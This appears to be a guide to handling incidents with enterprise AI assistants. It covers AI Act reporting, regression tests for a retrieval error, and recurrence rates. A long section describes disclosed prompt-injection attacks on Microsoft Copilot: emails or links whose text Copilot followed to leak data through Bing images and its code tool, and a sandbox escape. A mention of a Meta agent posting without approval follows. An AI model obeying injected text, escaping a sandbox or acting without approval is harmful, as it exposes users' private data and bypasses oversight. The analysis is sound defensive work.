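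| Support staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and organisations that use AI | In force |

The third duty applies to developers of the most capable models, such as those that many enterprise assistants run on. A company doesn't take on this duty merely by using one of these models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026.

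Many internal assistants will remain outside the high-risk rules after 2027. Annex III covers particular uses, including recruitment and decisions about promotion, dismissal and performance. An assistant that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that explains the leave policy doesn't make such decisions. The amended rules for AI in products don't count systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience as having a safety function. A system called an "assistant" can still qualify if its failure would endanger health or safety.

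High-risk systems already in use before the new rules start will come under them only after a significant design change, so some older HR systems could be exempt for years. A company that replaces its model and rebuilds its search should get legal advice before assuming that the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

Most providers will report incidents to a national authority. But a company that develops both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the EU's AI Office, which will pass the information on.

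Official guidance on reporting covers less than a full response plan. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, introduced draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents to authorities. Microsoft's four-step process is for restoring service. With either, a company still has to find employees who relied on a wrong answer and correct what they did. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that providers of high-risk systems will need.

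An incident outside the AI Act's high-risk rules can still be reportable under other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to notify a regulator of personal-data breaches that pose enough risk to the people affected. Showing an employee's medical certificate to the wrong colleagues could require notification even though the leave assistant isn't high-risk. The incident lead should involve the data-protection team as soon as personal data may have been exposed, and record when the company learned of it, because the notification deadline may fall before the postmortem is finished.

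## Preventing the same harm from happening again

A postmortem explains an incident, but preventing another one requires changing the system and checking that the change works. Suppose HR replaces the 2023 leave policy with the 2026 one on a Monday. On Thursday, the Dublin employee asks how much parental leave they get, and the assistant still says 16 weeks. HR corrects the employee, and an engineer deletes the old policy from the search index, but the assistant could make the same mistake with the travel policy next month.

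### Turning the incident into tests

The investigator first reproduces the error using the settings in the trace: the employee's role, the model and prompt versions, and a copy of Thursday's index. One attempt isn't enough because the model's answers vary. Suppose the assistant answers "16 weeks" in 14 of 20 attempts. The investigator then removes the 2023 passages from the copied index, changes nothing else and tries 20 more times. If the 16-week answer never appears, the old passages almost certainly caused it.

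Testing a repair takes more attempts when the fault is rarer. If a fault appears in 10% of answers, testers need 29 attempts without the fault before the chance of mistaking a useless repair for a successful one falls below 5%.

The next step is to find the general cause. Knowing that the assistant used the old leave policy identifies only one outdated document, so the investigator has to ask why it was still in the index. Suppose the indexing software adds new files and updates changed ones, but never checks for deleted ones. Every document deleted since launch would then still be in the index. Comparing the index with the intranet's list of files might turn up 61 such documents, including old travel rules and a cancelled bonus scheme, even though employees had complained about only one.

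The tester can now write the original case and its variants, some to check for the same fault elsewhere and others to check that the repair hasn't broken anything.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "How much parental leave do I get?", asked from Dublin | 20 weeks, citing the 2026 policy |
| "pat leave weeks ireland??" | The same |
| A question that the withdrawn travel policy used to answer | The current travel rule |
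| A question about the cancelled bonus scheme | No current scheme, with a pointer to HR |
| The leave question, with a copy of the 2023 policy in a team folder | 20 weeks |
| The leave question, in a conversation that began before the withdrawal | 20 weeks, correcting the earlier answer |
| "How much leave could I have taken in 2024?" | 16 weeks, described as the old rule, if the assistant may use the archive |

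Another test uses an invented rule, such as a "kayak allowance" of seven days. The tester publishes a harmless document containing the rule and confirms that the assistant can find it. They then withdraw the document and, after the next index update, ask again to confirm that the assistant no longer finds it. This checks the whole withdrawal process and, unlike the leave test, never goes out of date because it doesn't depend on a real policy.

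The tester should run the new tests on the faulty version before anyone repairs it. A test for the fault that passes on that version is useless because it doesn't detect the fault. Some of the variants should go in the holdout set.

After the repair, the team adds the tests to the check that every release must pass, whichever part of the system has changed. The tests will then still run if the company replaces its search software two years later, when nobody on the team remembers the incident. In production, an automatic rule can compare every retrieved policy with HR's list of current ones. If it finds a withdrawn policy, the team should reopen the original incident, because either the repair or its tests have failed.

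### Repairing one path or removing a class of failure

The withdrawn policy allows several repairs, which differ in how many future errors they prevent.

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Add "parental leave is 20 weeks" to the prompt | This wrong answer | Every other withdrawn policy, and a new error when the entitlement changes |
| Delete the 2023 leave policy from the index | Errors from that copy | The other 60 withdrawn documents |
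| Make the indexing software remove deleted files | Errors from all deleted files | Stray copies, and old policies that nobody deleted |
| Search only documents that HR has marked as current | Errors from unmarked copies too | Policies that HR marks wrongly, and valid documents that nobody marked |

Deleting one policy takes a minute and protects employees during the weeks it may take the team to change the indexing software. Restricting the search to marked documents removes the largest class of errors, but if HR has marked only 300 of its 400 valid documents, employees lose answers from the other 100.

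Providers face the same choice. Anthropic, for example, withdrew one faulty instruction and promised to run broad tests on every prompt change. Those tests could prevent more failures than the withdrawal did.

### Four sets of findings about Copilot

Software can list withdrawn documents, so a company can prevent almost all the failures they cause. Prompt injection is much harder to prevent because any text an assistant reads could contain instructions. Security companies have disclosed a series of such flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products.

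| Finding | Product | Microsoft knew by | Fixed | Published | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | June 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search | 4 June 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | June 2026 | None |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | August 2026 | None |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | July–August 2026 | 17 September, 11 and 15 November 2026 | December 2026 | None |

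EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft Copilot through which an outsider's email could make it reveal an employee's data without the employee clicking anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the security startup Aim Security found the flaw in January. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, discovered related problems in May and took five months in all. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, called that very slow, but said the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected and that it was adding more layers of protection.

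Exploiting **SearchLeak** required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Varonis, a data-security company, demonstrated the flaw. Microsoft rated it critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

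Varonis also found CoSnitch, which again started with a click. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says the company reported it in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. United Nations University points out that CoSnitch affected Microsoft's consumer product and that the enterprise version's flaws were separate. It still matters to employers whose staff connect work accounts to the consumer version. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they didn't need to do anything. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, it isn't publicly known how Microsoft fixed the flaw.

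**ReLeak** comes from the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three ways an email could make Copilot send out data without a click. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft fixed them on its own servers and again said that customers needed to take no action. Faisal's subheading says Microsoft reported that no customers were affected, but the article itself attributes this statement to Cato. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) also attributes a related statement to Cato, that the company knows of no exploitation.

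Some headlines presented this research as criminal activity. The full title of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but researchers built the attacks and there are no known victims. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) has the same problem in its headline about SearchLeak, though the article credits security researchers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* correctly describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration.

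Attackers may have used these flaws undetected, even though there is no known exploitation. Varonis says CoSnitch could move data without triggering the alerts that security teams rely on, and Goldman reports that EchoLeak hid the source of its instructions from the user. Both companies sell security products and benefit from alarming findings, but if they are right, a real attack would have been easy to miss.

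### Which findings share a cause

In both EchoLeak and ReLeak, Copilot came across an outsider's email while working for the user and treated text in it as instructions. ReLeak therefore had the same general cause as EchoLeak, although the data could leave by new routes. Faisal reports that these routes came from abilities Copilot had gained, such as writing files and running code.

SearchLeak and CoSnitch both relied on a link that made Copilot run an outsider's text as if the user had typed it. Microsoft could stop this by making users confirm any request that arrives through a link, but that would not stop instructions in an email, which EchoLeak used. The two findings therefore share only part of their cause with EchoLeak. The closest match is one of CoSnitch's three flaws, which involved hidden text in a web page.

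CoSnitch also isn't evidence that the SearchLeak fix failed, because Varonis had reported CoSnitch six months before that fix. The order in which companies publish flaws is little help in judging whether a repair held. The Next Web describes EchoLeak, SearchLeak and an earlier Varonis finding, Reprompt, as three disclosures in six months, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak were a year apart.

SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws could both leak data through Bing's image service, and this shared route is the best evidence of an incomplete repair. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, and Cato reported the ReLeak flaws by 20 August. SearchLeak required three weaknesses at once, so repairing any one would have stopped it, and the fix may have left the Bing route open. Outsiders can't see which weakness Microsoft repaired because it made the change on its own servers.

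Microsoft also seems to have patched the three ReLeak routes individually instead of fixing the weakness behind them. It closed the one that used Copilot's code tool on 17 September, but the other two stayed open for another 55 and 59 days. Cato says the underlying weakness was that Copilot couldn't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made".

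That verdict is fair for the email problem, but the number of findings is a poor measure of progress. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that Cato used AI agents to probe Copilot and refine its methods. The increase from one flaw found in 2025 to three in 2026 may partly reflect a more thorough search.

### Filters and structural limits

Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw in AI agents is that they process trusted and untrusted data together. He saw two remedies: ad hoc controls, or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. Until such a design exists, a company can filter out suspicious text or restrict what the assistant can read, send and do.

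A filter is meant to detect malicious instructions before the model follows them. It lets employees keep all the assistant's features, but it can miss attacks. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the filter's mistakes are independent. Microsoft's protection against injected prompts failed to stop any of the three ReLeak attacks, according to Faisal. Filters also block some genuine emails. If a company receives 50,000 outside emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, the assistant will miss 50 genuine emails daily.

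Structural limits on what an assistant can read or send still work when malicious text tricks the model. Willison (2025) explains that data leaks from such attacks require access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but also takes away something useful to employees.

| Limit | What it prevents | What employees lose |
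|---|---|---|
| Leave outside email out of general searches | A stranger's email affecting an unrelated question | Answers such as what a supplier said about Friday's delivery, unless they select the email |
| Connect fewer private sources | Leaks from the sources left out | Answers from those sources |
| Stop replies from contacting anything outside the company | Data leaving through images and links | Web images, previews and some web searches |
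| Switch off code and file creation when a conversation contains outside text | Data leaving through those tools | A chart made from a customer's spreadsheet, for example |
| Ask the user before data leaves the company | Silent transfers | Time, and some protection once people approve requests without reading them |

How much these limits reduce an assistant's usefulness depends on what it is for. A leave assistant needs HR policies and a few facts about the employee, so it can work without email from outside the company, web images or code. A general assistant such as Copilot is useful largely because it reads email, searches files and creates documents, so applying every limit in the table would remove many of the reasons to buy it. A company could instead use separate assistants, one that reads outside email but not HR files, and another that reads HR files but nothing from outside.

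Permissions alone don't help much here, because the assistant acts with the rights of the employee it is serving. The Next Web notes that SearchLeak could reach whatever the signed-in user could. Cleaning up overshared folders is worthwhile because it reduces how much an attack can take, but employees still need access to their own confidential email, so an attack could still reach it.

Structural limits can also fail. Copilot's code tool ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, but Cato's researchers found a way around it. Exceptions are another weak point because a trusted service may pass data on to an untrusted one, as the Bing route shows. A company should test each limit in its release check. The tester can use a test account containing only invented data to try every permitted way of sending something out, then check the network logs for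 traffic to unapproved addresses.

Even if every route for sending data out is blocked, an injected instruction could make the assistant give a wrong answer, such as saying that employees get 16 weeks of leave. Filters are still useful against that. For confidential data, where one successful attack can do lasting harm, I would rely mainly on structural limits and use the filter as an extra layer.

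### What public incident databases collect

A company can also learn from failures elsewhere. The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted developers to avoid repeating known failures, as the aviation industry does with formal reporting systems that also collect near-misses. The database gathers reports of harm, mostly from the press, and groups those about the same event. Its record of Meta's incident, *Incident 1471* (2026), is based on one article from The Verge. The database's reports on EchoLeak include Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025).

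The database calls a new event with the same causes, harms and system a "variant" and groups it under the original incident. Variants don't need to have been made public elsewhere, so companies can add cases that no journalist covered. Because variants don't add to the number of incidents, anyone measuring recurrence has to count them separately.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news articles and AI to write summaries and label each event as an incident or a hazard. It is meant to help policymakers, developers and others see patterns of risk. In early December 2026, it held about 19,565 entries, ranging from a breach of Canadian government networks to Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction.

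The Copilot entries show how unreliable the automatic labels can be. Under the OECD's own definition, a flaw that nobody has exploited is a hazard, not an incident. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) calls SearchLeak an incident because Microsoft patched it "after being exploited", which contradicts Microsoft's account. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) also counts the CoSnitch demonstration as an incident, and wrongly lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among the affected products. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) combines Reprompt with sexualised images made by another company's chatbot. A count based on these entries would include three Copilot incidents, although none of the flaws is known to have harmed anyone.

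Both collections depend heavily on what becomes public, so they are more useful for designing tests than for estimating how common errors are. For example, a developer who reads the Meta record could check whether their own agent can post to a forum without approval.

To find out whether the databases reduce repeat failures, researchers would have to compare organisations that turn records into tests with similar ones that don't. They would also have to search equally hard for the same failures in both groups, including failures that nobody reported. The number of records, visitors or downloads can't show whether the databases have this effect.

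### Measuring recurrence

Inside a company, a simple measure is:

**recurrence rate = repeats of a repaired cause ÷ answers in which it could have recurred**

A repeat is an incident that has the same general cause as an earlier one and happens after the team has declared the repair complete. For withdrawn policies, the repeat rate would be the number of repeats divided by the number of answers about HR rules. The company should also report a separate rate for near-misses, such as when the search retrieves a withdrawn policy but the model does not use it.

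Raw counts can be misleading when usage changes. Suppose employees report four repeats in one quarter and eight in the next, while the number of HR answers grows from 100,000 to 400,000. The count has doubled, but the reported rate has halved, from 4 to 2 per 100,000 answers.

Now suppose the company has also added a report button, and the share of repeats that employees report has risen from 20% to 50%. The true number of repeats has then fallen from 20 (4 ÷ 0.20) to 16 (8 ÷ 0.50), and the true rate has fallen from 20 to 4 per 100,000, or by 80%. The company can estimate the reporting share by checking how many of the repeats detected by its automatic rule were also reported by employees. This estimate will be too high or too low if employees tend to notice different repeats from those the rule detects.

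According to the OECD monitor, AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring incidents as a share adjusts for growing press coverage, but it doesn't give a rate of harm, because the share also falls when newspapers print more stories about new products.

If a failure was already rare, not seeing it for a while after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. By the rule of three, if the original rate was 4 per 100,000 answers, the company needs about 75,000 answers without a repeat before it can be confident that the rate has fallen. It can find out much sooner by rerunning the kayak-allowance test.

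The rate also depends on how broadly the team defines the cause. If the cause is "a wrong answer", every error counts as a repeat, but if it is "the 2023 leave policy", an error from the old travel policy doesn't. The team should write down the definition before making the repair, so that nobody can improve the rate later by narrowing the definition.

The result for Copilot also depends on the definition. If the cause is defined as an outsider's email controlling the assistant, ReLeak added three repeats of EchoLeak's vulnerability. None counts as a repeat incident, because nobody is known to have used the flaws against a customer. Calculating a rate of actual harm would require the number of successful attacks, including undetected ones, and the number of requests in which Copilot read text from outside. Probably only Microsoft could estimate both.
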